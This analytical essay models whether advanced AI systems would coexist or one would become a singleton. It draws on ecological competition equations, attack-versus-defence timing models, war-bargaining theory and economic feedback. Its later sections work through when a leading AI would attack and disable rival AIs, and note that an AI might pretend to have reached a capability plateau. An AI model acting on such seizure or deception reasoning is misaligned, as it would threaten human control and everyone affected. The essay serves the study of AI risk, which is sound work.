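| A specialised task | Training for the task would cost the rival more than it could earn | General models become good enough without special training |
| Private data | The owner won't share it | A sale, a leak or artificial data that works as well |
| Fast local responses | Signals take time to travel | The rival rents a data centre nearby |
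| A legal jurisdiction | The law bars foreign systems or favours domestic ones | A change of government or a trade deal |
| Customers who refuse to depend on the rival | They fear spying or being cut off | Refusal becomes too expensive |

Location looks like the weakest of these niches, since a strong system can run copies wherever it can get hardware. Private data gives a weaker system more protection, but a hospital that won't sell its records may still use the best available AI to analyse them on its own premises, in which case the stronger system gets the work.

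Buyers' refusal to depend on a rival could create the most durable niche, because the leader can't overcome it by improving. A government that won't let a foreign AI run its army may use taxes to pay for a much worse domestic one. If the foreign system becomes more capable, the government has more reason to keep it out. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a₂₁ would then fall as the leader grows. Only a few buyers can afford to refuse, and they lose more by using inferior AI as the leader's advantage grows.

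AI systems with different customers can still have overlapping niches, because they also compete for inputs. In one of the models Cui and colleagues describe, overlap depends on how much of each resource both competitors use, with more weight on resources that are valuable, abundant or slow to renew. Suppose two AI systems have no customers in common but need the same chips, and each depends equally on customers and chips. Their overlap is 0.5. If the supply of chips recovers four times more slowly than the supply of customers, chips get four times the weight, and the overlap rises to 0.8. Under Chesson's condition, the weaker system could survive a rival with 1.5 times its competitive ability at an overlap of 0.5, but not at 0.8. A legal AI could therefore lose its niche to a system that has never given legal advice but can pay more for chips.

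### Specialised services

The best-known argument for a world of specialised AI comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler proposes a model called comprehensive AI services, in which many systems that each perform a limited range of tasks together provide everything a general superintelligence could. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can improve itself without any single self-improving agent.

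Drexler argues mainly that optimising a system for one task removes whatever the task doesn't need. A race car, for example, has no room for a busload of passengers. Extra abilities use computing power, so developers who care about cost will leave them out. Separate systems can also learn largely unrelated fields, such as organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations, in parallel, and merging their daily work would bring little benefit.

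He pictures the services as tiles that cover the space of possible tasks. When a new task falls into a gap, a service that builds other services creates one for it. Customers would have no strong reason to buy a general agent, because they could get each result from a system designed for it.

This division of labour doesn't imply a multipolar outcome, as one of Drexler's examples shows. He describes a translation system containing thousands of small networks that learned during training to specialise in different aspects of language. They divided the work much as he predicts, but all belonged to one system. A single company could likewise own the systems in every niche. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists economic concentration among the subjects Drexler says little about, along with the trend towards models so large that only a few developers can compete. Drexler also accepts that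 people will probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it, and that advanced services would make them easier to build.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. For example, a group of agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone if one assigned the work, another searched for market news and company filings, a third extracted the figures, and a fourth wrote code to analyse them.

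Tomašev and colleagues argue that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. The software around a model can also make it better in one area and worse in others. Standard protocols let agents find and hire each other. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network of agents to grow denser as these protocols make agents easier to combine, and think the network could become generally intelligent gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better system for assigning tasks.

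This gives a less capable agent a way to support itself, but its position might not be secure. Whoever runs the system that assigns the tasks could replace a specialist or dictate its price. Tomašev and colleagues also note that the agents may be copies of a single underlying model, in which case one supplier would provide all the agents in the patchwork.

### A general system in every niche

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) argues that Drexler's report missed the importance of foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy.

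In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one critic argues that AI has moved towards a single unified system, with three big labs and three big models instead of a market of modular services. The critic says that millions of copies of GPT-4 aren't millions of independent AIs, because they have the same memories and mostly the same values, and an upgrade reaches all of them. The reply is that general ability doesn't remove the pressure to specialise. Human assistants can do many things, but human work is still divided into professions.

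Specialised copies of one general model could work in a thousand professions, and the economy would look as diverse as Drexler expected. But if one developer controls all the copies, they count as a single competitor for power. An independent company that adapts a rented model has a niche only as long as the model's owner keeps renting it out.

The specialist's main defence, its lower price, also looks weaker than it did. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares two OpenAI models released eleven weeks apart. The newer one, a budget model, costs a fifth as much per token as the older flagship but beats it on seven of ten tests of agentic and professional work. So the developer of the best model may also sell a cheap one that is good enough. A small specialist could still undercut it, but the difference in price would have to cover the cost of training the specialist.

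In his more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), Drexler argues that AI is a resource rather than a creature. He notes that developers now combine diverse models into larger systems and use them in thousands of roles. This describes current practice reasonably well, but it doesn't settle whether the outcome is a singleton, because one owner could control the resource, and AI systems that were more like creatures could still have many rivals.

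### Are models specialising or converging?

If leading models have different strengths, a weaker system might stay in use for the tasks it does best. Most of the evidence suggests there are few such tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median is 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category.

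Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks, including four that imitate paid professional or agentic work. Across 96 models and settings, a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and the four work-related tests didn't form a separate group. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and release date explained about half of the variation in that component. Using several dimensions instead of one still improved Zhu's predictions of a model's score on a missing test, but the improvement was small and depended on the statistical method.

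Some evidence also suggests deliberate specialisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large general dimension in benchmark scores and a second, barely significant one. Models that score high on the second are good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general dimension. There may be one underlying ability, so that a developer who improves it gets better at everything. Or the skills may be unrelated, and developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, a weaker developer could find a niche in skills the leader hasn't paid to improve. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for this explanation. But even if it is right, a developer with enough money and data can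 keep filling the gaps.

The leading model varies by task. Kaliaperumal reports that in mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 was 15 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of repairing large software projects, while Sol was 12 points ahead of any model from another company on a test of long professional tasks. Yet across 14 benchmarks, using Sol for everything gave on average 97.6% of the best available score, so a customer would gain little by picking the best model for each one. The scores come from OpenAI's launch table, which included only two models from other companies, so the real gain may be larger.

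Choosing a model for each question works better than choosing one for each benchmark. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks. The best model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%, and an ideal choice for each question raised this to 88.8%, after a correction for lucky answers. The ideal choice could also match the best model's accuracy at 85% lower cost, because cheap models could answer many of the questions. A real system would gain less, since the ideal one knows in advance which model is likely to succeed. Most of the researchers also work at Martian, a company that sells software for choosing between models. Still, the result suggests that weaker models have a place on easy questions, which don't require the leader's extra ability.

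Differences between labs' strengths may not last long enough to support a niche. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares coding and science scores for 34 models from ten labs. The two scores have a correlation of 0.72, but labs emphasise them differently and sometimes change which one they favour. DeepSeek, for example, went from relatively strong reasoning to relatively strong coding. A rival that depended on DeepSeek's neglect of coding would have lost that advantage within a few releases.

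Benchmarks also measure only how similar the models' skills are. Two models with the same skills can both survive in different countries if each government bans the other country's model. Models can also compete for the same chips even when their skills differ. So converging skills close the niches that come from specialised tasks, but they are weak evidence about niches that come from law or distrust.

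### Can trade keep a weaker system alive?

A system that is worse at everything can still be worth trading with because of comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Suppose two AI systems can each produce engineering designs or safety audits, and each has its own hardware.

| System | Designs per hour | Audits per hour | Designs given up per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
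| Weak | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The weak system is worse than the strong one at both designs and audits, but it gives up fewer designs to do each audit. In an hour, it can do ten audits or make one design. If it sells the audits for 0.3 designs each, it earns 3 designs instead of 1. The strong system gets ten audits for 3 designs, whereas doing them itself would mean giving up 5. Both systems are better off, however far ahead the strong system is in absolute terms.

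But the gain from trade may not cover the weak system's upkeep. The strong system will never pay more than 0.5 designs per audit, so the weak one can earn at most 5 designs an hour. If its electricity and repairs cost the equivalent of 6 designs an hour, it can't survive on trade.

A more serious problem is that Ricardo's argument takes each party's hardware as fixed. England couldn't turn Portuguese workers into English ones, but a strong AI can run a copy of itself on a weak AI's chips. The copy would produce 10 designs an hour, so as long as designs keep their value, the strong system can pay up to 10 for hardware on which the weak one earns at most 5. The weak system's owner would do best to switch it off and rent out the chips. The owner might get rich, but there would be one fewer independent AI. Comparative advantage therefore protects the weak system mainly where the strong one can't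 use the weak one's hardware, for example because the law forbids it or the chips need different software.

Trade also doesn't prevent theft. In this example, the strong system gains 2 designs an hour by trading and 10 by taking over the hardware, before subtracting the resources needed to run it. Seizure is the better option if those resources, plus the resources lost to the attack and any retaliation spread over the life of the chips, are worth less than 8 designs an hour. Being useful as a trading partner makes the weak system a slightly less attractive target, but its main protection has to come from defences, allies or law.

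Drexler's 2026 essay gives a reason why a strong party might not try to take a weaker one's resources. If advanced AI could increase total resources a thousandfold, getting a bigger share would matter much less than making sure the growth happens. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. The thousandfold growth is then worth about twelve times as much as raising one's share from 50% to 90%. He acknowledges that this reduces the motive for conflict but doesn't provide security, because a rival could still turn its resources into weapons. An AI that values each additional unit of resources equally would not have this reason for restraint.

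### Where the biological analogy fails

The test of growing from rarity and Chesson's distinction between being different and being equally strong apply to anything that competes for limited resources, including companies and AI systems. The predictions are less reliable outside ecology, because the equations hold each competitor's traits fixed. Cui and colleagues restrict their analysis to periods too short for new species to evolve, but AI developers can release a new model every few months, possibly before competition between the old ones has played out.

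*Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* describes an experiment with evolving strains of yeast and a bacterium. In that experiment, differences in fitness explained 48% of the variation in how strongly pairs coexisted, while niche differences explained only about 9%. Unlike microbes, which adapt blindly, an AI developer can see which niche is profitable and train a model for it.

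AI systems can also copy each other's skills, which can raise a weaker system's ceiling but also increase its overlap with the leader. Suppose the system with a ceiling of 50 and an overlap of 0.4, which survived at a size of 12, copies the leader's methods and raises its ceiling to 80. It can now tolerate an overlap of up to 0.8. It grows to about 20 if the copying raises the overlap to 0.7, but disappears if the overlap reaches 0.9, even though it is more capable than before. A follower that can't catch up completely may therefore be better off staying different from the leader.

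Mergers have no close parallel among competing animals. Two weak systems can pool their data and chips to become one stronger competitor, or the leader can buy a specialist along with its niche. Either way, fewer independent systems remain, even though competition has driven none of them out.

Extinction is also less final for software than for species. A company can store an unprofitable model for almost nothing and restart it years later if conditions improve. But the model has no power while it is stored, and the leading system may have moved far ahead by the time it returns.

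Like Langley's model, the Lotka–Volterra equations leave out direct attacks. Under these equations, a system of size 12 can coexist indefinitely with one of size 95, but in a real contest the larger system might destroy the smaller one.

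## From a capability lead to control over rivals

A more capable AI must disable its rivals before they can protect themselves if it is to control them. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a lead in capability matters only if it speeds up an attack or leaves the rival too little time to respond.

### A race between attack and defence

In their lag-attack-defence model, an attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no completed defence. A completed defence stops every attack. "Take-off" here means the period between an AI's creation and the point at which it acts autonomously and is able to carry out an attack or a defence. The model has four durations:

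- Take-off time (TT) is the length of that period.
- Lag time (LT) is how much later the follower's take-off begins than the leader's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs after take-off to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs after take-off to plan and carry out a defence.

The leader can attack TT + AT after its take-off begins, and the follower has a defence after LT + TT + DT. Take-off time cancels out, so the leader wins if

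AT < LT + DT

A follower that can defend itself as quickly as the leader can attack still loses, because it starts later. It survives only if defending takes less time than attacking and the difference is greater than its lag behind the leader.

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as normally distributed and calculate the chance that the leader wins. The first two rows of the table are their examples, and the last two apply their method to other numbers. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

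| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.3% |
| 27 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 50% |
| 15 ± 9 | 30 ± 9 | 3 ± 1 | 17% |

In the second row, the lag and the defence together take 18 units of time on average, 12 less than the attack, so the leader wins only if chance variation closes that gap. The last row has the same averages but more uncertainty, and the leader's chance of winning is over fifty times higher. Real uncertainty about how long a superintelligent attack would take is surely much greater than in any of these rows, so an estimate as low as 0.3% deserves little confidence.

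Faster attacks and defences can help the leader if the lag stays the same. If both AIs in the second row could attack and defend ten times faster, an attack would take 3 units and a defence 0.3, but the lag would still be 15, so the leader would almost certainly win. Conversely, a shortage of resources can protect the follower. In an example from the paper, an attack takes 100 units, a defence 50, and the lag is 51, so the follower would be ready after 101 units and the leader just wins. If scarcity makes attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 units and the follower is ready after 126. Scarcity can protect the follower in this way only if attacks take longer than defences. The example also assumes that scarcity doesn't lengthen the lag, though a shortage of chips might well do so.

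### When attackers and defenders have different limits

The simple model gives both AIs the same take-off, attack and defence times. A more general version in an appendix lets attack and defence times depend on the target, but not on who is attacking. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that one could give every AI its own times, and leave it at that. With the leader as 1 and the follower as 2, the leader then wins if

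TT₁ + AT₁ < LT + TT₂ + DT₂

Take-off time no longer cancels out. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, take-off lasts 12 months for both AIs, an attack takes four months and a defence takes two. The table shows how the result changes if one AI differs from this baseline.

| Change | Leader can attack at month | Follower has a defence at month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 20 | Leader wins |
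| Follower's take-off lasts 6 months | 16 | 14 | Both survive |
| Leader needs 10 months to attack | 22 | 20 | Both survive |
| Leader can never mount a successful attack | Never | 20 | Both survive |
| Follower can never mount a defence | 16 | Never | Leader wins |

The last two rows show the effect of a plateau. If the leader levels off before it can disable its rival, the outcome is multipolar, no matter how early the leader started. A follower that levels off before it can defend itself loses to a leader that can attack and chooses to, however short the lag between them. A follower that keeps improving, but more slowly, has a longer take-off or defence time, so it may still survive if the leader's attack takes long enough.

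The follower might also attack. Its attack succeeds if LT + TT₂ + AT₂ is less than TT₁ + DT₁, assuming the leader spends its time on defence. So a leader that can't attack is not necessarily safe, and a later system with a higher ceiling could still become the singleton.

This version of the model still assumes that a completed defence lasts forever. That is plausible if defence means meeting a fixed standard, such as repairing every flaw in a piece of software. A limited follower that meets the standard is then safe from a leader that keeps improving. But if a defence works only against attackers of similar ability, it will eventually fail. Suppose the follower levels off at a capability of 10, its defence works against attackers up to three times as capable, and the leader is also at 10 but doubles every six months. The defence fails after nine and a half months. Whether rivals with unequal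 limits can coexist therefore depends heavily on whether a completed defence keeps working as attackers improve, and the answer probably differs between kinds of attack.

Differences in when AIs become able to defend themselves also complicate Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for a multipolar world, which rests on the hope that some of the surviving AIs will be aligned. They note that the extra constraints of alignment may make aligned systems slightly less capable, an effect known as the "alignment tax". If this delays their defences, aligned AIs are less likely to survive.

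### When an attack is worth the risk

An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. In a second version of the model, each AI chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. If W is the value of winning, N the value of not attacking and F the value of a failed attack, an AI attacks when its chance of success is above

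(N − F)/(W − F)

Suppose an AI values winning at 100, not attacking at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It attacks if its chance of success is more than 20%. If trade sanctions or retaliation reduce the value of a failed attack to 0, it needs a chance of more than 60%. If a failed attack is no worse than not attacking, any chance of success is enough.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect winning to be worth far more than peace to the leading AI, because a surviving rival could interfere with its plans or overtake it later. They conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, and that followers will almost always defend themselves, because being destroyed is much worse than the effort of defending. To make attacks less attractive, they suggest giving AIs goals that can largely be achieved without supremacy, such as ones that put little weight on the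 distant future. In the example, if winning were worth only 65, the AI would need a 67% chance of success to justify attacking.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. Suppose an AI thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the follower, expects its rival to defend itself, and believes that only the leader's attack could work. Its chance of success is then half the leader's chance, so it attacks only if the leader's chance is above 40%, compared with 20% if it knew it was ahead.

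An AI that might be behind also has to worry about being attacked first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see this as a strong reason to defend instead of attacking, but it applies only if a follower could finish its defence in time. If it couldn't, an AI would lose either way if it turned out to be the follower, and would gain more by attacking if it turned out to be the leader. Uncertainty about which AI is ahead therefore deters attacks least when they are fastest.

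To become a singleton, the leader has to beat every rival, which is usually harder when there are more of them. If it has a 92% chance against each of nine rivals, and these chances are independent, it has a 47% chance of beating them all. It also has to divide its resources among the attacks, which slows them down. But if all nine rivals run on the same software, one flaw could expose them all, and the leader's chance could stay close to 92%. Ten AIs from one developer may therefore offer little more protection against a singleton than two. Having more developers would also tend to shorten the lag between the first and the second.

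### Why rivals might not strike a bargain

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs can't avoid conflict by making a deal. This seems odd at first, because fighting is wasteful. Fearon (1995) explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that two sides that agree on their chances of winning can normally find a settlement they both prefer to war. Suppose two sides can either divide $100 or fight for all of it, with even chances of winning and a cost of $20 each. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

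If the leader instead has a 90% chance of winning, fighting is worth $70 to the leader and −$10 to the follower. The leader will accept any deal that gives it more than $70, and the follower would rather take nothing than fight. So a deal can avoid war without preserving a multipolar world, because it may leave the follower with too little to remain an independent power.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational opponents still fight. The first is that they may have private information about their strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake without revealing how it planned to win. An AI that has found a flaw in a rival's defences has the same problem, because proving that the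 flaw exists would let the rival repair it.

AI capabilities are also hard to measure. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn a benchmark score into a chance of military victory. He is writing about wars between AIs and humans, but AIs would face a similar problem in judging one another, although they might be better at this than humans.

Fearon's other reason is that opponents may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose two sides divide something worth 1 every year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's, so all the years together are worth 10 today. The rising side's chance of winning a war is 30% now and will be 80% from next year on. If they fight, each side loses 1, whoever wins.

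If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most everything this year and 0.1 in every later year, because the rising side will be strong enough to demand the rest. That is worth only 1.9, so the declining side attacks. Both sides would do better with a permanent 70–30 split, worth 7 and 3, but the rising side can't credibly promise to honour it once it is stronger.

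Capability limits affect how much power can shift. In this example, the declining side prefers peace if the rising side's chance of winning will level off at 34% or less. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy's similar observation that a declining power has much less reason for a preventive war if its challenger has limited room to grow. A plateau that everyone knows about could therefore make a leader less likely to attack a follower, or a follower less likely to risk attacking a leader early. But an AI may find it hard to prove that it has reached a plateau, and it has an incentive to pretend that it has.

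Goldstein also cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational opponents may be able to avoid war through repeated bargaining if power shifts gradually. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, so an AI that is about to reach runaway growth could provoke an attack even while it is still weak. Its rivals could ask it to limit its self-improvement, but Goldstein notes that any compromise that allows some improvement also shifts some power.

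There can be only one singleton, but rivals could draw lots for the position. Fearon argues that people can do this with things they can't divide, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. An AI that lost the draw would have a strong reason to go back on the agreement while it still could.

None of this makes war certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance helps determine whether a particular dispute leads to war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that a leader might keep a bargain if it had enough to gain from trade.

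### When the stronger side only probably wins

In the lag-attack-defence model, an attack either certainly succeeds or certainly fails. Economists who study conflict usually give each side a probability of winning that depends on what it spends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention two such rules, where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower devote to the conflict:

- Ratio rule: the leader wins with probability C₁^m/(C₁^m + C₂^m)
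- Difference rule: the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁)))

The constants m and k set how decisive an advantage is.

| Leader and follower | Ratio rule, m = 1 | Ratio rule, m = 5 | Difference rule, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 97% | 73% |
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 97% | 99.995% |
| 10 and 8 | 56% | 75% | 88% |

In the second row, both sides have ten times as much computing power as in the first. This doesn't change the follower's chances under the ratio rule, but it reduces them almost to zero under the difference rule. Forecasting whether the leader will win therefore requires a contest rule as well as a growth law, and nobody has measured either for advanced AI. Takahashi's argument that extra computing power adds little foresight would suggest a low m.

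If outcomes are probabilistic rather than all-or-nothing, the shape of take-off matters again. A leader that pulls far ahead late in its take-off has a better chance of winning a fight, even if its rival is still the same number of months behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that their conclusion about take-off depends on the all-or-nothing assumption.

They also assume only one round of conflict, because the first encounter will probably settle the matter. Repetition often makes cooperation easier, because people who cheat today can expect punishment tomorrow. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why that fails here. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and both prefer peace to an open gunfight, but neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because he would already be dead.

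A leader may also have repeated opportunities to disable its rivals. If there is a 2% chance each year that one AI succeeds in disabling the rest, a multipolar world has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. If the risk starts at 2% and halves every year, that chance is about 96%. Lasting coexistence therefore requires the risk to keep falling, which could happen if capabilities level off while defences continue to improve.

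### Does more investment favour attack or defence?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacks will probably take less time than defences. They cite cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. But this advantage may disappear as both sides invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws. In both models, growing investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

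Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find any given one. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender misses.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

AI systems could make a search for flaws much more thorough, so the most dangerous period might come early, before defenders have found nearly all of them. But the last row assumes that the defender can find every flaw if it searches hard enough. If five flaws are too subtle for a follower at its plateau but not for the leader, the follower can't find them by searching more and would need help from a more capable system.

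Layers of defence have a similar limitation, because they protect better against many weak attackers than against one much stronger attacker. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that relatively small increases in the number or quality of defences may offset exponential growth in the number of independent attackers. If each of six independent layers stops 90% of attacks, one attack in a million gets through. If there are ten times as many attackers, a seventh layer keeps the expected number of successful attacks the same. But if a more capable attacker gets past each layer half the time, one in 64 of its attacks gets through all six.

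Even equal capabilities don't guarantee safety. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the balance between attack and defence may be especially decisive near a performance ceiling, because defenders can no longer rely on being more capable. In some fields, such as biotechnology, a weaker system might cause harm that a stronger one can't easily undo. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore gives a pessimistic assessment of relying on defence, which would have to work in every relevant field. With ten such fields and an independent 95% chance of success in each, defence would work in all ten only about 60% of the time.

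A moderate advantage for attackers may be worse than a large one. In the model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence is strong and worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because they then pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When attackers have a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quicker and less destructive. A quicker war would be of little benefit to an AI that could never recover from its first defeat.

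### Deterrence between states

A follower that can't defend itself may still survive if it can retaliate. Nuclear-armed states can't reliably stop each other's missiles, but an attacker would suffer terrible damage even if it won. In the expected-utility example, if retaliation cut the value of winning from 100 to 55, the leader would prefer peace, worth 60, even if victory were certain. The rule that a defenceless follower loses at any lag therefore holds only if the leader's attack also disables the follower's ability to retaliate.

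*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could launch cyberattacks on its data centres. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) also describes physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure needed for training. Sabotage would let rivals limit the AI capabilities of whichever state is ahead.

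The lag-attack-defence model leaves out the possibility that rivals act before the leader's take-off is over. Whether they can stop it depends heavily on how long it lasts. If rivals need three months to notice a dangerous project and one month to disrupt it, they can stop a take-off that lasts a year, but a three-month take-off is over before they can act. Satellites can spot new data centres, but a secret improvement to an algorithm may leave no visible sign. The threat of disruption is also one-sided if only one state can protect its data centres.

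Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect states to threaten sabotage in any case, and favour measures to make the situation more stable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic. It applies Fearon's two reasons for war to a race for superintelligence and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant, mainly because of commitment problems. A state on the verge of superintelligence has no obvious way to guarantee that it won't use it against other states.

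Deterrence also requires an opponent with something to lose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that deterrence fails against actors such as suicide terrorists. A cheap AI that anyone can copy and hide might be similarly hard to deter, though it would probably be too weak to dominate anybody.

### Coalitions against a leader

AIs could also combine against any system that tries to dominate them. Hendrycks has proposed such a coalition, which works only while no member outweighs the rest. It would use its combined strength to restrain the system seeking dominance, whereas the coalitions in Langley's simulations pooled resources to outgrow a leader.

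When AI systems plateau at different levels, a coalition of the weaker ones can make domination much less likely. If domination takes a threefold advantage, a leader with a ceiling of 10 can dominate one follower with a ceiling of 3, but nine such followers have a combined capability of 27 if their capabilities add up. They may not, since nine weak chess players who consult one another don't play like a grandmaster. The followers also have to act together, even though each would prefer to let the others take the risk and the leader can offer some of them a better deal.

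If the leader can reach a kind of growth that the others can't, a coalition only delays the point at which the leader becomes more capable than all of them combined. Suppose ten AIs all start at a capability of 1. One grows exponentially, while the other nine have a returns exponent of 0.5. The leader passes the combined capability of the other nine at about t = 4.6, when it is at about 100 and each of them is at about 11. The coalition would have to restrain the leader before then, while the leader could still truthfully say it was too weak to threaten them all.

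## Economic feedback between a leader and a follower

A leader in AI could leave its rivals too poor to compete without attacking them, if better AI earns it more money and it spends that money on chips and research. Sytsma (2026) models this process in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for the research organisation RAND. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback widens its lead until a follower can't restore the balance. Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could turn its wealth into control over others.

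### Three gaps and what drives them

The model describes two blocs of countries and three gaps between them: the quality of their AI technology (T), how widely their economies deploy it (D), and the hardware they have to run it (H). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means parity, 0.69 means a twofold lead, and 4.6 means a 100-fold lead. The leader starts with some outside advantages, and once these have faded, the gaps follow three equations:

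dT/dt = s₁T + b × min(D, H)

dD/dt = s₂D + ρT − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = s₃H + μY

- The self-feedbacks s₁, s₂ and s₃ give the speed at which each gap would grow by itself. They are negative if the follower catches up, for example by copying.
- Learning from deployment, b, is how much wider use improves the technology, by producing data and experience.
- The push from quality to deployment, ρ, is how much better technology encourages wider use. (It has nothing to do with the ρ in Chesson's condition.)
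- Reinvestment, μ, is how much a lead in income, Y, adds to the lead in hardware.
- The brake, τ, slows deployment that has outrun the hardware.

If investment responds quickly to differences in productivity, Y equals T plus whichever of D and H is smaller.

Hardware counts as scarce in this model when the leader's deployment lead is bigger than its hardware lead. This definition is slightly odd because two blocs with equally enormous chip supplies would both have "scarce" hardware as soon as one deployed more AI than the other.

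The technology self-feedback, s₁, combines returns to research with copying. Under the growth law dS/dt = S^(1 − β), a small logarithmic gap between the leader and the follower changes at a proportional rate of −β times the growth rate of capability. If β is −0.3 and capability grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year, then without copying the gap widens at 15% a year. If the follower closes more than 15% of the gap each year by copying, s₁ becomes negative.

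### When hardware is abundant

Sytsma gives a set of values called "stable gap", in which all three self-feedbacks are −0.15, b is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With abundant hardware, only the first two equations matter. The technology gap shrinks if 0.15T is greater than 0.2D, which means D is less than 0.75T. The deployment gap shrinks if 0.15D is greater than 0.4T, which means D is more than 2.67T. The two gaps therefore can't shrink at the same time, and both widen if D is between 0.75T and 2.67T.

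The same reasoning gives the general test. The gaps close if

s₁ + s₂ < 0 and s₁s₂ > bρ

The second condition compares the forces that close the gaps with the loop in which technology and deployment reinforce each other. The first condition is still necessary because two positive self-feedbacks also have a positive product, so they could satisfy the second condition even though both gaps would grow by themselves.

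With the stable-gap values, s₁s₂ (0.0225) is less than bρ (0.08), so the gaps widen. Once the gaps settle into a fixed proportion to each other, they double about every five years. The gaps are logarithms, so doubling one squares the leader's advantage. A twofold lead becomes fourfold after five years and 16-fold after ten.

### When hardware is scarce

If hardware is scarce, the leader learns only from the AI it can actually run, so H replaces D in the technology equation. Income pays for hardware, which gives a different test:

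s₁ + s₃ + μ < 0 and s₁(s₃ + μ) > bμ

| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Each self-feedback | −0.15 | −0.2 |
| b, ρ and μ | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05 | 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Abundant hardware | 0.0225 < 0.08, so gaps widen | 0.04 < 0.81, so gaps widen |
| Scarce hardware | 0.015 > 0.010, so gaps close | 0.02 < 0.09, so gaps widen |
| Speed when hardware is scarce | Gaps halve in 32 years | Gaps double in 4.5 years |

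In the stable-gap column, a physical limit preserves the balance between the blocs. The leader has better AI but can't run enough of it to pull away. With these values, hardware can't stay abundant for long, because the deployment gap would grow to more than three times the hardware gap, at which point the brake takes effect. But the gaps close very slowly. A tenfold lead would still be more than fourfold after 20 years, which is presumably why Sytsma calls this gap stable.

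The second column shows how scarcity can hold back the follower instead. Sytsma chose values that make every lead fade quickly by itself but make learning and reinvestment strong. Scarce hardware still slows the leader, since its gaps would double every year if hardware were abundant. But the leader's extra income buys more hardware, which lets it run more AI, learn more and earn more. The follower needs the same hardware and has less money to buy it.

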